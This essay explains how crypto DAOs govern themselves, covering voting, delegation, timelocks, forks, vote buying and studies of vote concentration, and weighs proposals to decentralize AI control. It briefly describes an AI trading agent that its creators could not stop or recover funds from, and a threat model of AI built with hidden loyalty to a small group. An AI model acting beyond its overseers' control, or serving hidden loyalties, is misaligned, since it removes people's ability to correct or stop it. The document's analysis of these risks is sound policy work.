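# What decentralized crypto governance reveals about proposals for decentralized control of AI

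## How crypto projects make decisions

Crypto projects are software networks that many separate parties run together. Most are used to hold, move or lend money. Bitcoin, the oldest, started in 2009. Ethereum, which went online in 2015, also lets people build other programs on it. No company owns these networks, but somebody still has to repair the software, set the fees and spend the common funds. Since 2016, many projects have given some or all of those decisions to the people who hold their tokens, under voting rules written into software. Some technologists want to govern artificial intelligence in a similar way, so the behaviour of these projects is evidence about that proposal.

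### The basic parts

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep by following the same rules. The computers add new transactions in batches called blocks, each linked to the one before it. Anyone who altered an old entry would have a record that no longer matched everyone else's. Validators are operators whose computers check transactions and add them to the record. On Ethereum, a validator must first deposit tokens, earns more for doing the job, and can lose the deposit for doing it badly. Bitcoin instead relies on miners, who use computing power and electricity to win the right to add a block.

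A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain. Some work like money and some like shares, and many carry a vote. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs as written whenever someone calls it. For instance, a lending contract takes deposits and lends them to anyone who posts enough collateral, with no step in the code where a loan officer could refuse.

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a body whose members decide by votes tied to smart contracts. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025), a DAO typically governs an application, such as a lending service, and consists of additional smart contracts that contain the rules for changing it. Most DAOs use token-weighted voting, in which each token counts as one vote, much like shares at a shareholders' meeting. People who use the service every day but own no tokens therefore have no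 vote.

### One proposal from start to finish

Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, compared nine mature projects and sorted the power to decide into six layers.

| Layer | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Agenda access | Who may put a question to a binding vote |
| Voting and delegation | Who casts the votes, and on whose behalf |
| Decision thresholds | How many votes make a decision |
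| Execution constraints | What stands between a passed vote and its effect |
| Emergency authority | Who may step in when the ordinary process is too slow |
| External dependencies | Which outside data and services the system relies on |

They separate the layers because a project can be wide open at one and closed at the next. In a hypothetical case, Ana holds some of the ten million tokens issued by a lending DAO, and she wants to cut its loan fee from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent.

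Someone with a proposal starts by posting it on the project's forum, where people debate it. Usually anyone can post, but moderators, established delegates and unwritten custom all affect which ideas get any further.

The next step is an informal poll, often on Snapshot, a website where token holders vote without paying transaction fees. Balietti and colleagues warn that because Snapshot runs outside the blockchain ("off-chain"), the DAO may not honour the result and someone could tamper with the database. For Ana, the poll is mainly an easy way to find out whether the real vote is winnable.

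The binding vote requires a formal proposal, including the code to change the fee. If Ana can't program, she needs someone else to write it. She probably also needs a minimum amount of voting power, say 100,000 tokens, or a sponsor who has it. This minimum keeps out spam, but it also means that large holders, or people they trust, control which proposals reach a binding vote.

Then token holders vote on the blockchain itself ("on-chain"), and a smart contract counts the tokens for and against. Many holders keep their tokens but assign their votes to a delegate, mostly to save time. Judging a change to a lending system takes hours of reading, and a small holder's vote will almost never alter the result, so few small holders have reason to do it. A delegate can follow every proposal and publish reasons for each vote, and some DAOs pay for this work. A holder who dislikes the reasons can delegate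 to someone else. But delegation can concentrate votes in far fewer hands than the tokens, as it has in many DAOs.

The vote on Ana's proposal counts only if it reaches the quorum, the minimum voting power that must take part. Suppose her DAO sets it at 400,000 tokens. Madhwal and colleagues point out that whether a quorum prevents a handful of people from deciding for everyone depends on how the votes are distributed. If one delegate holds 500,000 votes, the DAO reaches quorum whenever that delegate votes. If holders have delegated only 300,000 votes in total, the DAO cannot decide anything until they delegate more. Ana's proposal also needs enough votes in favour, which may mean a simple majority, a larger one, or a minimum lead of yes over no.

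If the proposal passes, the fee still does not change immediately, because most mature DAOs have a timelock, a fixed delay between a vote passing and its taking effect. The approved code sits in a public queue for, say, two days. During that time, anyone can check that it does only what Ana promised in her post, and borrowers who object can repay their loans and leave. But if a programmer finds on the second day that the code would also empty the treasury, the timelock can prevent this only if someone has the authority to cancel the change. A longer delay gives people more time to inspect changes, but it also holds up urgent repairs.

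After two days the contract changes the fee without needing a manager's approval. In some other projects, a multisig carries out the last step. A multisig is an account that acts only when a set number of named key holders sign, such as five out of nine. If the vote is an off-chain poll and a multisig holds the funds, the token holders' vote is only advice, which any five of the nine key holders can ignore. The key holders then have effective control, meaning the power to decide outcomes in practice, even if the project's website says the community owns it.

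### Power outside the vote

The process Ana went through can easily take weeks, while a thief who finds a flaw in a lending contract needs only minutes to exploit it. Many DAOs therefore keep a security council, a small group that can pause or change the system in an emergency without a general vote, usually through a multisig. A timelock is also an effective safeguard only if someone, such as the council, can cancel a harmful proposal while it is queued. But the council holds power separately from the token holders, and Madhwal and colleagues judge such bodies by fairly ordinary constitutional questions: how wide the powers are, what has to happen before the council may use them, how long they last, and whether the token holders can review the decision or replace the members.

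External dependencies are easier to overlook. Ana's lending contract needs the price of ether, Ethereum's own currency, to calculate whether a loan still has enough collateral. A smart contract cannot look this up, so it relies on an oracle, a service that feeds outside facts into the blockchain. If the reported price is too low, the contract will seize collateral from borrowers who did nothing wrong. Whoever selects the oracle, or can replace it quickly, therefore has power over every borrower.

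A DAO also depends on the people who write the blockchain's software and the people who run it. In *Proof of Stake* (2022), a collection of his essays, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin warns against measuring safety by the number of computers. Thousands of validators offer little protection if they all run the same program and its developers make a mistake or turn corrupt. Validators also have power of their own, since they decide which transactions go into the record, but that power is limited. Fred Ehrsam, a co-founder of the crypto exchange Coinbase, notes in Paradigm's *Governance Minimization* (2020) that Bitcoin's miners can reverse past transactions but cannot print unlimited bitcoin. Users' own computers would reject a block that broke the supply rules.

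### Voting and forking

That last limit exists because every participant chooses which software to run. Suppose the developers of a blockchain publish new rules, and a third of the users object. Those users can keep running the old version. If they do, the blockchain splits in two when the new rules take effect. The two blockchains share the history from before the split but record new transactions separately, so someone who had 100 tokens before the split has 100 on each afterwards. A fork is any change of rules or history that can split a blockchain in this way when some participants refuse it.

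A vote settles a question for everyone, including the losing side, but a fork lets that side keep its own version of the blockchain. *Blockchains should not be democracies*, an essay on these two forms of governance, likens the threat of a fork to mutiny and treats it as the main check on the small teams that informally run Bitcoin and Ethereum. But a fork needs many supporters. A blockchain is useful because other people use it, so a version that exchanges, merchants and programmers ignore may be worth close to nothing.

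In 2017, Buterin used the difficulty of forking to explain why it matters whether a token vote is binding or advisory. After an advisory vote, users still have to install the new software, so a change that few people want can fail because too few install it. After a binding on-chain vote, the change takes effect automatically, and opponents have to organize a fork to undo it. The two systems would have the same result if forking took no effort, but because it is difficult, a binding vote puts the burden on the minority.

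Forking also works much better for a blockchain than for an application that runs on one. In 2021 Buterin gave the example of MakerDAO, a lending project whose contracts hold other people's ether as collateral. If an attacker won control of its votes, the community could copy the code and start a new MakerDAO, but the ether would stay in the old one, under the attacker's control. Users of such an application can escape a hostile decision only if they can withdraw their money before it takes effect. For this reason he argued for long delays before decisions take effect, such as ninety days.

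### The argument over binding votes

Crypto's leading figures have disagreed about on-chain voting since at least 2017, when Ehrsam wrote a post in favour of experimenting with it. He called governance the "most vital problem" in the field, a phrase that the Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* quoted in 2018. Supporters of binding votes argued that a network that can amend its own rules should improve faster than one that waits for everybody to agree. They also thought voting was more honest about who made the decisions. The documentation for Tezos, a blockchain that adopts upgrades by on-chain vote, argued that older networks only looked leaderless, and that in practice a core team of developers or the miners made the choices. Critics never fully answered this point, which is serious because informal power is hard to see and even harder to vote out.

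Vlad Zamfir, an Ethereum researcher, answered Ehrsam the same year. According to CasperLabs' *Vlad Zamfir's Theories on Governance*, he was concerned about legitimacy, because a decision holds only if the community accepts the institution that made it, and developers, coin holders and the people who run the computers all want different things. In *The problem with voting*, the writer Nadia Asparouhova described their dispute as one about the sovereignty of people versus code, but she was more struck that every supposedly new model in Ehrsam's post still relied on voting.

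Buterin objected more specifically in 2017 that token holders are only one group of users, and that the richest of them have the most influence. Few holders vote, so a modest holding can swing a result. He wanted to keep token votes because nobody can fake ten million tokens by opening ten million accounts, but only as one signal among several, alongside the developers' view, polls of users, the project's published plans and its settled norms. The community could disregard an advisory vote that someone had plainly bought, whereas a binding vote would already have taken effect. In *Governance, Part 2*, a 2018 essay reposted in 2019, Buterin complained that projects were nevertheless extending token votes to choosing who runs validators and who receives development money.

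By 2021 vote buying had become his central worry. He reasoned that a holder's expected loss from selling a vote is the harm a bad decision would do to that holder, multiplied by the chance that the vote tips the result. If a bad decision would cost each of 1,000 holders $100, and a single vote has a 1 per cent chance of tipping the result, the seller's expected loss is $1, so a $2 bribe is worth taking. The expected loss to all the holders together is $1,000. Because every holder faces the same choice, an attacker can buy a ruinous decision for a fraction of the damage it does.

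An attacker may not even need willing sellers, because they can borrow tokens instead. A token combines a vote with a financial stake, on the theory that people with money at risk will vote carefully, but lending markets let a borrower have the vote without the stake. Someone can post ether as collateral, borrow a DAO's tokens, vote with them and return them. The borrower owes a fixed number of tokens whatever their price, so they lose nothing if the vote makes the tokens worthless.

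Buterin admitted that open bribery was much rarer than this reasoning predicts. He credited community spirit, immature markets for borrowing votes, and the fact that most of the tokens often belonged to a few large holders who know one another and are hard to bribe. If the last explanation is right, making DAOs more equal by spreading tokens more widely would remove one of their protections against bribery.

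Ehrsam had moved some way towards the critics by then. Writing for Paradigm, an investment firm, in 2020, he said there was little if any evidence that on-chain voting had sped up projects' evolution, and that token holdings were a poor measure of who had a stake in a project. He now wanted governance of any kind to decide as little as possible, so that people could build on a system without fearing that its rules would change against them. He still expected votes on matters that code cannot settle in advance, such as how to spend a treasury. Buterin accepted that projects needed some collective way to pay for shared work and agree on upgrades. In January 2026 he was still calling token-holder voting inefficient and open to capture, but he wanted to improve DAOs rather than abandon them, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*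 (2026).

Limiting what votes can decide does not remove the risk of abuse, because the decisions that are hardest to automate include some of the most profitable to control. Spending a treasury, for example, requires people to judge who deserves money, and anyone who gains control of that decision can award the money to themselves.

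## The case for decentralized control of AI

People use the name "decentralized AI" for four different arrangements, and only two of them are about who makes decisions.

### Four arrangements with one name

Decentralized AI can mean that a model trains or runs on many people's computers instead of in one company's data center, as on the Gonka network. In Fortune (2026), Gonka's founders compared it to Bitcoin and Ethereum and hoped that pooling chips from many organizations would make the biggest cloud companies "optional".

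Decentralized control can also mean open weights, the published numbers that make up a trained AI model, which anyone can copy and run. It can mean ownership through tokens, which entitle their holders to a share of a model's income and perhaps to a vote. Finally, it can mean control by a community whose members decide what to train, who may use the model and when to switch it off.

A project can have any one of these without the others. A company could distribute its training over twenty sites and still make every decision itself. It could publish a model's weights without giving the people who download them any say in what it builds next. A token may pay its holder without carrying a vote. Distributed computing and open weights affect who can get hold of AI, which matters a good deal for power, but only token ownership and community decisions concern who governs it.

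The term "decentralized AI" is popular enough that even Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is associated with it. He published a 6,500-word manifesto on AI in 2026. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) agreed with the goal but called him the last person to trust with it.

### Goertzel's argument

Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who has worked on general-purpose AI for decades, makes the most detailed case that decentralization is the safer choice. He heads SingularityNET, a blockchain network for AI services. His argument in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* starts from the observation that AI systems now help build their successors. He expects this to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and then to far more capable AI.

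He deliberately sets a low target, arguing that an AGI need not share human values as long as it never destroys, enslaves or torments humanity. The question is which way of building an AGI is most likely to meet that target.

Goertzel rejects the approaches of two leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI. By his account, Anthropic wants the world to keep the option of pausing AI development, with labs in several countries able to check that the others have stopped. He says OpenAI wants the United States to stay ahead and defensive uses of AI to grow faster than offensive ones. He objects that a pause is enforceable only if dangerous AI needs huge data centers that inspectors can find. His objection to OpenAI's plan is that anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its defensive behavior, and that the customer, who may be an army, decides how to use it.

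Goertzel's alternative is Hyperon, a system that combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning and a search procedure that writes and tests small programs. It would run on ASI:Chain, a blockchain his colleagues are building, across many machines with no central owner. He argues that safety depends on seven conditions, or "hinges", and that this design does well on each.

| Hinge | The question | Goertzel's answer for Hyperon on ASI:Chain |
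|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Will the first AGI need a giant computer that governments can find and watch? | No. It can run on ordinary, scattered machines, so nobody can lock it up |
| Observability | Can people see what it is doing, and whether it has rewritten itself? | Yes. People can read its reasoning steps and query its store of knowledge |
| Takeoff | Will self-improvement be gradual or sudden? | Nobody knows, but small, readable improvements are safer at any speed |
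| Forkability | Can someone copy it and run it alone for their own ends? | They can copy the code, but not the live network that makes it powerful |
| Lead-scaling | Will the large network stay ahead of small breakaway copies? | Yes. Each new participant improves the whole |
| Offense–defense | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders more? | Thousands of independent watchers help defenders, though engineered diseases remain very hard to stop |
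| Stewardship | Do those in charge want what is good for people, and are they competent? | A network serves a blend of its participants, if its rules prevent capture |

The argument is roughly that if AGI can run anywhere, no government can stop it, so decentralization is unavoidable. If a stolen copy is much weaker than the live network, the argument continues, the network can contain whoever stole it. The remaining question is how the network governs itself, and Goertzel expects a "constitutional collective" to govern better than a company seeking profit or a state seeking dominance.

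So the conclusion rests mainly on chokepoint, on forkability and lead-scaling together, and on stewardship. Observability matters too, but it is mostly an argument for Hyperon's readable reasoning, because a company could run Hyperon in its own data center and read the same steps. Outsiders would then have to trust the company's account of them, however.

The premise that AI has no chokepoint currently looks weak. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that greater intelligence has required ever more computing power, data and electricity, so AI systems are getting bigger and moving into larger data centers. Goertzel's Hyperon might reverse this trend, but he himself writes "if" about reaching AGI with it. His argument is also somewhat circular, because he says his architecture would bring about a world without a chokepoint and then gives the missing chokepoint as a reason to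 prefer that architecture. He would answer that new capabilities reach everyone within months, whoever leads. But inspectors can still find a rival that catches up using its own giant data center.

Goertzel calls forkability the crux. He reasons that the network's value lies in its shared and constantly updated knowledge, its market of cooperating programs and its members' reputations, none of which someone who forks the network can take with them. This is plausible for a marketplace, but whether it holds for intelligence is an empirical question that can't be tested yet because the necessary system doesn't exist.

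If he is right about copying, stewardship matters much more, because the only AGI that matters is the one the network governs. In Bitcoin and Ethereum, the threat of a fork restrains the people in charge. But if a network is hard for a terrorist to copy, an honest minority would struggle to copy it too, so members would have much less of this protection if someone captured the votes.

Goertzel acknowledges several of these problems. He admits that an attacker may need an advantage in only one field, and that a small group might be able to design a plague with an AI a tenth as capable as the network. He also says a determined state might rebuild the network's advantages elsewhere. He describes capture of the governance, for instance by large token holders, as an unsolved problem. ASI:Chain is meant to counter this with reputation-weighted votes and constitutional limits on what the collective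 may do, but he calls a robust version of this a design goal rather than a guarantee.

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes a cryptographic scheme to make copying harder, but acknowledges that a properly authorized group can still use the system badly and that a quorum gives no protection against someone who can create fake members. He says that decentralization avoids the failures peculiar to central control but leaves many others possible, and that the world would still need working human governance during the transition from AGI to superintelligence. This claim is much narrower than "decentralized AI is safe", and it leaves the hardest part, governing that transition, to institutions he has yet to build.

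### Polosukhin's user-owned AI

Illia Polosukhin co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He then founded NEAR, an AI company that turned to blockchain partly because it had no good way to pay student programmers in countries such as China and Ukraine. In *User-Owned AI*, an interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he worried mostly about manipulation. If people come to see the world through an AI assistant, anyone who can secretly make a small change to it can alter what they believe. The assistant will also hold most of their private information.

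He therefore wants AI that users own and can check. The model would run in a sealed mode on Nvidia's chips, which hides both the model and the user's data from the owner of the machine. Polosukhin estimated that this mode requires 1 to 5 per cent more computing, whereas a mathematical proof that the right model had run would make the work about 1,000 times slower. But everyone has to trust Nvidia, which certifies the chips, so the system has an external dependency, like a lending contract that relies on a price oracle.

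Each model would have its own token. Someone who wanted to train a large model would issue the token and use it to pay the people who supply chips, data and research. If customers later paid to use the model, the token holders would share the revenue. When Labenz asked who would decide which version was good, Polosukhin answered that he was creating a market for such decisions, in which anyone could start a model and pick its ingredients.

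That is less democratic than "user-owned" sounds. The founder of a model makes the main choices, token holders get paid, and users who are unhappy have to switch to another model. Competition may well discipline founders better than votes would, but only if users have several good models to choose from, and according to the interview, building a competitive one takes around $100 million in resources.

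Polosukhin expects votes on some questions, such as which uses to forbid. For these he suggests AI delegates that learn a token holder's opinions and vote accordingly, without the private agenda a human delegate might have. He also described an AI agent that his colleagues had launched with $10,000 to trade on Twitter sentiment. It had made about $4,000, and they could not stop it or take the money back.

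Labenz said that a billion such agents made him nervous. Polosukhin replied that an agent doing business in the physical world would need a legal jurisdiction, whose courts could enforce rulings against it. This requirement is sensible, but it conflicts with the example, because an agent that a court can stop is not beyond everyone's control.

### Buterin's case for dispersed power

Vitalik Buterin takes a partly similar position but does not propose putting AI under token holders' control. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that people must choose which technologies to develop because the pursuit of profit alone will not pick the safe ones. By 2025 he was calling for "powerful regulations" to slow dangerous technologies, in a post quoted by Bitcoinist.

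In February 2026 Buterin returned to the weakness of decentralized governance. According to Erdscribe, he thought many voting and market mechanisms had failed because people have too little time and attention to operate them, and that language models could supply the missing judgment. That resembles Polosukhin's AI delegates, but Buterin is much warier of autonomous agents. The same month, ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reported that he had objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI in a reply to a developer who had built such an agent.

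Buterin's latest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), is a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticized the view that employees who think their lab is building something catastrophic should resign and warn the public. Alexander wanted to preserve a fallback called Plan C, in which the labs that care most about safety race ahead, pause just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin compares this with the openly nationalist case for winning the race and concludes that the two plans are almost the same. Both rest on the claim that their supporters are the good side and should therefore get there first.

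Buterin judges Plan C by asking whether the world would be better if everybody followed it, and he thinks it would be worse. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he expects several labs following the plan to see one another as threats and start an arms race. He also doubts that promises to share the wealth would give people in other countries any legal claim to it. He favours publicly available models, defenses spread across many institutions, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. He has only "medium confidence" in all of these views.

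None of those four measures requires a token. In his essay, Buterin argues against letting one lab or country hold a decisive lead, and a person could accept that argument while thinking token voting is a poor way to govern anything.

The advocates also have a stake in crypto projects. Buterin co-founded Ethereum. NEAR's validators must lock up its token, so more AI business on the network would tend to raise demand for the token. Goertzel runs SingularityNET, and The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 260* introduces him as chief executive of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, a merger of crypto projects. *The Path to Robust deAGI*, an abstract of one of his talks reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, presents a "token-coordinated" ecosystem as the protection against capture by a company or state. These interests are a good reason to look at how such institutions have behaved in practice,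 though they don't make the advocates' arguments wrong.

### The case for a few identifiable parties

Critics make the same accusation against the labs, whose leaders have begun to call for a coordinated slowdown. These critics suspect the warnings are a way to get rivals banned. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or higher.

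If the danger is that large, somebody may need to stop the work. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees with Alexander about whether workers should quit but notes that Alexander also supports a global pause.

To enforce a pause on AI development, governments have to know who could build the dangerous system, get a commitment from each of them, check that the machines have stopped and punish anyone who cheats. A centralized lab has an address, executives and high electricity use. It is unclear who would sign an agreement for a network of several thousand operators, some of them anonymous. Token holders could vote to stop, but the vote would bind only the operators who kept following the network's rules.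 Once a model's weights are public, other people can keep running it even if the original developer stops.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary safety rules. A regulator can require a company to test a model before release, and fine it if it doesn't. To enforce this rule on a token network, the regulator would first have to find someone who both controls the release and can be fined. Goertzel replies that such enforcement will fail anyway, but this depends on his disputed premise about hardware.

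A few parties are easy to inspect, but they could also take control of everything. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a careful attempt to weigh the two dangers in considering whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build AGI into a single project.

Merging Western AI companies into one project would probably reduce racing between them, which might otherwise lead them to neglect safety. But regulation could also reduce some of this racing, and competitors have reasons to expose each other's faults. The effect on racing with China is unclear. A merged project could pool its computing power and gain a longer lead, which would leave time to slow down later, but China might respond by merging its own efforts. The effect on security is also unclear, because a single project would have fewer sites to protect but attackers would have much more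 reason to target it.

Forethought argues against merging because of the risk that it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor with the skill to detect misconduct, would face less pressure to sell its best systems to everyone else, and would work more closely with the government. This would make it easier for a small group to seize permanent control, perhaps by building AI with a hidden loyalty to them. The project's designers could include checks and balances, but these would only be policies, which the project might ignore once it was powerful enough. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that merging would be harmful on balance, partly because it puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who thought that chance was 50 per cent might reasonably prefer the single project.

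Forethought compares one AI project with several, but the several are companies that a government can regulate, so the comparison does not support control by thousands of token holders. Forethought also concludes that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them, and that applies to token networks too.

Some people take a position in between. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He wants a well-funded research commons rather than unconditional openness. According to Belshaw's summary in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, the essayist Alex Chalmers thinks decentralization works only inside a framework that can set boundaries and step in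 when things go wrong.

### Five tests

Crypto's record can show what token holders and communities do when they control something valuable, which is the subject of Goertzel's stewardship premise. It cannot show whether Hyperon will work or whether AGI will need a giant data center. The claims above lead to five tests.

The first consideration is how widely power is spread, because everyone on the decentralized side promises to spread it. This depends on how few people, acting together, could pass or block an important decision. A large membership is weak evidence of this. It would count in a project's favour if its founders and biggest holders sometimes lost votes that mattered to them, and against it if a handful of accounts decided most questions or a few key holders could ignore the result.

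Accountability requires that the people affected by a decision can find out who made it and why, and can then reverse it, remove those responsible or obtain compensation. A public record of votes helps, but much less if the voters are anonymous. The strongest evidence of accountability would be a case in which officials lost their positions or were penalized for a mistake. A case in which people without tokens suffered losses and had nobody to complain to would be evidence against it.

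A system resists capture if nobody can buy, borrow or manoeuvre their way into control for less than control is worth. A successful takeover is clear evidence of failure. The absence of takeovers is harder to interpret, since it may mean only that the treasury was too small to be worth stealing, or that a few insiders already held enough votes to block any outsider. The most informative cases are those in which someone with plenty of money tried to take control and failed.

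Whether an institution can stop harm in time depends on how long the harm takes and how long the institution takes to notice and act. An emergency stop that worked, and that its holders then submitted to review, would count in a project's favour. But if nine people control the stop, that is evidence that power is concentrated, even when they use it well. A project should not get credit for both decentralization and a fast rescue without an account of who carried out the rescue.

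Freedom to leave means that people who reject a decision can go elsewhere without losing most of what they had. Forks that survived and withdrawals that went through in time would be evidence of this freedom, while trapped funds or abandoned copies would be evidence against it. For AI, this freedom also creates a risk, because anyone who can leave with a copy of a system can remove its safeguards. It also protects only participants, since people who have never used a system can still be harmed by it and can't protect themselves by leaving.

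Centralized labs face the same questions, with shareholders, boards and governments in place of token holders. A lab's published promise to pause deserves no more trust than a DAO's published constitution until someone has had to rely on it.

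## Who holds the votes in crypto organizations

The spread of power is the easiest of the five tests to apply to crypto projects, because most of their votes and delegations are public. The most recent figures come from Madhwal and colleagues, who measured how votes were distributed in many DAOs on 5 October 2026. In the median DAO, one delegate held 41.6 per cent of all delegated votes, and the ten largest delegates held 97.8 per cent.

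The researchers started from all 7,864 organizations on Tally, a website where DAOs hold on-chain votes, instead of picking well-known projects. Most of these organizations had never had a proposal. After removing test versions, duplicates and DAOs whose tokens they could not match to a database of market prices, they had 54 left, 52 with usable data on delegates. Only 25 had completed a vote in the past year. The sample therefore includes some barely active DAOs and leaves out any that vote only on Snapshot.

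### Three measures of concentration

Ana's lending DAO can illustrate the study's three measures. Suppose the holders of its ten million tokens have delegated one million votes to five people, and the quorum is still 400,000.

| Delegate | Votes | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 420,000 | 0.42 | 0.1764 |
| Chloe | 250,000 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Dev | 150,000 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Emre | 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
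| Fay | 80,000 | 0.08 | 0.0064 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.2778 |

Economists use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares, which here is about 0.28. It would be 1 if Ben held every vote and 0.2 if all five delegates held equal shares. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so Ben's share alone accounts for well over half of the index.

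The Nakamoto coefficient, named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, is the smallest number of delegates who together hold half of the delegated votes. Ben has 42 per cent, and he and Chloe together have 67 per cent, so the coefficient is 2. If five delegates had equal shares, it would be 3.

The third measure, which Madhwal and colleagues call the Effective Quorum Coalition, is the smallest number of delegates whose combined votes meet the quorum. Ben's 420,000 votes are enough on their own, so the measure is 1. If the DAO raised its quorum to 500,000, he would also need Chloe's votes.

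Meeting the quorum doesn't guarantee that Ben wins. He loses by 580,000 votes to 420,000 if everyone else votes against him, but he wins easily if only Emre and Fay do.

The median DAO in the study is much like Ana's. Its HHI was 0.25, about what four equal delegates would produce, its Nakamoto coefficient was 2, and one delegate could meet the quorum. Of the 38 DAOs for which this last measure could be calculated, 24 had a largest delegate who could meet the quorum alone. The same was true of 14 of the 23 active DAOs, so dead projects don't explain the result. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was higher than the total delegated vote. Some DAOs were less concentrated, including one whose largest delegate held less than 5 per cent. Turnout was low almost everywhere, with a median of 4.3 per cent of the token supply.

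Madhwal and colleagues stress that these figures describe what large delegates could do. Showing that delegates collude or that anyone has captured a DAO would require evidence from particular votes, such as a side payment. The figures also count accounts rather than people, so if Ben and Chloe were the same person, Ana's DAO would be more concentrated than it looks.

Voting is also concentrated in DAOs that use Snapshot. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2026) covers 570 of them between July 2020 and September 2024. On average, the three largest voters cast about two-thirds of the votes. The mean number of voters per proposal was 363, but the median was 28.

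Studies from the early years of DAOs found much the same. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) examined 21 DAOs in January 2023 and found that fewer than ten delegates held a majority of the votes in 17 of them. It also found a slight trend towards wider distribution. It is unclear whether this trend has continued, because the later studies cover different DAOs, but growth alone does not seem to spread voting power. In the 2026 data, DAOs with more valuable tokens had more delegates and token holders, but their votes were not detectably more evenly distributed. That comparison covers only 28 DAOs, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

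### How voting rules concentrate power

Founders and early investors often start with a large share of the tokens. But some of the concentration of voting power comes from rules that DAOs adopted for good reasons, according to *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines the code and documentation of 48 active DAOs with large treasuries.

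In 36 of the 48 DAOs, token holders must register an account to vote. Registration is meant to exclude tokens that should have no vote, such as those in the treasury or those that employees have not yet earned. But it also excludes most of the tokens that are entitled to vote, since holders had registered only 21 per cent of them on average. Many holders keep their tokens on an exchange, which holds them in its own accounts, or deposit them in lending contracts that have no function for registering. In 14 DAOs, exchanges and such contracts held more tokens than all the registered voters combined.

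Letting exchanges vote would raise turnout but could concentrate voting power further. In 2022, Binance, the largest crypto exchange, registered to vote in Uniswap, a token-trading service. After a public outcry, it withdrew and called the registration a mistake. People had reason to worry, because exchanges had already used customers' tokens to help take over another network, Steem. Pahari and colleagues propose that exchanges instead pass the votes on to their customers, as stockbrokers can.

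Fifteen of the DAOs make holders lock up, or "stake", their tokens before they can vote, to guard against people who buy tokens just before a vote and sell them just after. This seems to work, because none of the DAOs that used it had suffered such an attack. But Curve, another trading service, gives the most votes and the largest share of its profits to people who lock their tokens for four years, and few people want to give up the right to sell for that long.

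Intermediaries solve this problem for them. A company or protocol such as Convex locks the tokens, passes on most of the profits and gives the customer a substitute token that can be sold at any time, but it keeps the votes. As a result, a rule that made votes harder to buy left a single intermediary with about half the votes or more in each of four organizations. When Pahari and colleagues collected their data, Convex controlled 53 per cent of the votes in Curve and 46 per cent in Frax. StakeDAO, a similar service, controlled 57 per cent in Angle, and Aura, another, controlled 65 per cent in Balancer.

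Delegation can also concentrate votes, because most DAOs let an account assign its votes to only one delegate. In a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates held at least five percentage points more of the vote than the ten largest holders voting with their own tokens. In Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the gap was 19.5 points. In about 40 per cent of the DAOs with delegation, however, the difference was negligible. Delegated votes were less concentrated than direct ones only in 0x, which lets holders divide their votes among several delegates.

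### Accounts, insiders and voting blocs

Even a perfect list of accounts and their owners would not show which owners reliably vote together. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups voters by their past votes and measures how many tokens each group holds. It also shows how much power a modest bloc can have when others don't vote. Suppose the holders of half of all tokens don't vote, and the small holders who do vote favour a proposal by two to one. A bloc with 12.6 per cent of all tokens can defeat it. The small holders cast 37.4 per cent of all tokens, about 24.9 in favour and 12.5 against, and the bloc brings the votes against to 25.1.

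One version of their measure depends only on the largest bloc. A score of 1 means that this bloc holds half the tokens counted, and lower scores mean it holds more. Aave, a large lending project, averaged 0.54, which corresponds to a bloc with roughly 69 per cent. Uniswap averaged 0.74, or about 60 per cent. These figures call for some caution because the method sorts voters into three groups, so the largest always holds at least a third, and because people who all vote to repair an obvious bug will look like a bloc even if they agree about nothing else. The authors also warn against using the scores to rank DAOs against one another.

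*The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the people who build these projects also control them. It covers 872 DAOs that voted on Snapshot from late 2020 to the end of 2022. The researchers identified accounts belonging to the owners, administrators and developers of DAOs, whom they call "contributors". In the median DAO, contributors to that DAO or another cast only 4.3 per cent of the votes. But in 66 DAOs they held a majority on average, and in 178 the DAO's own contributors had decided at least one proposal by themselves.

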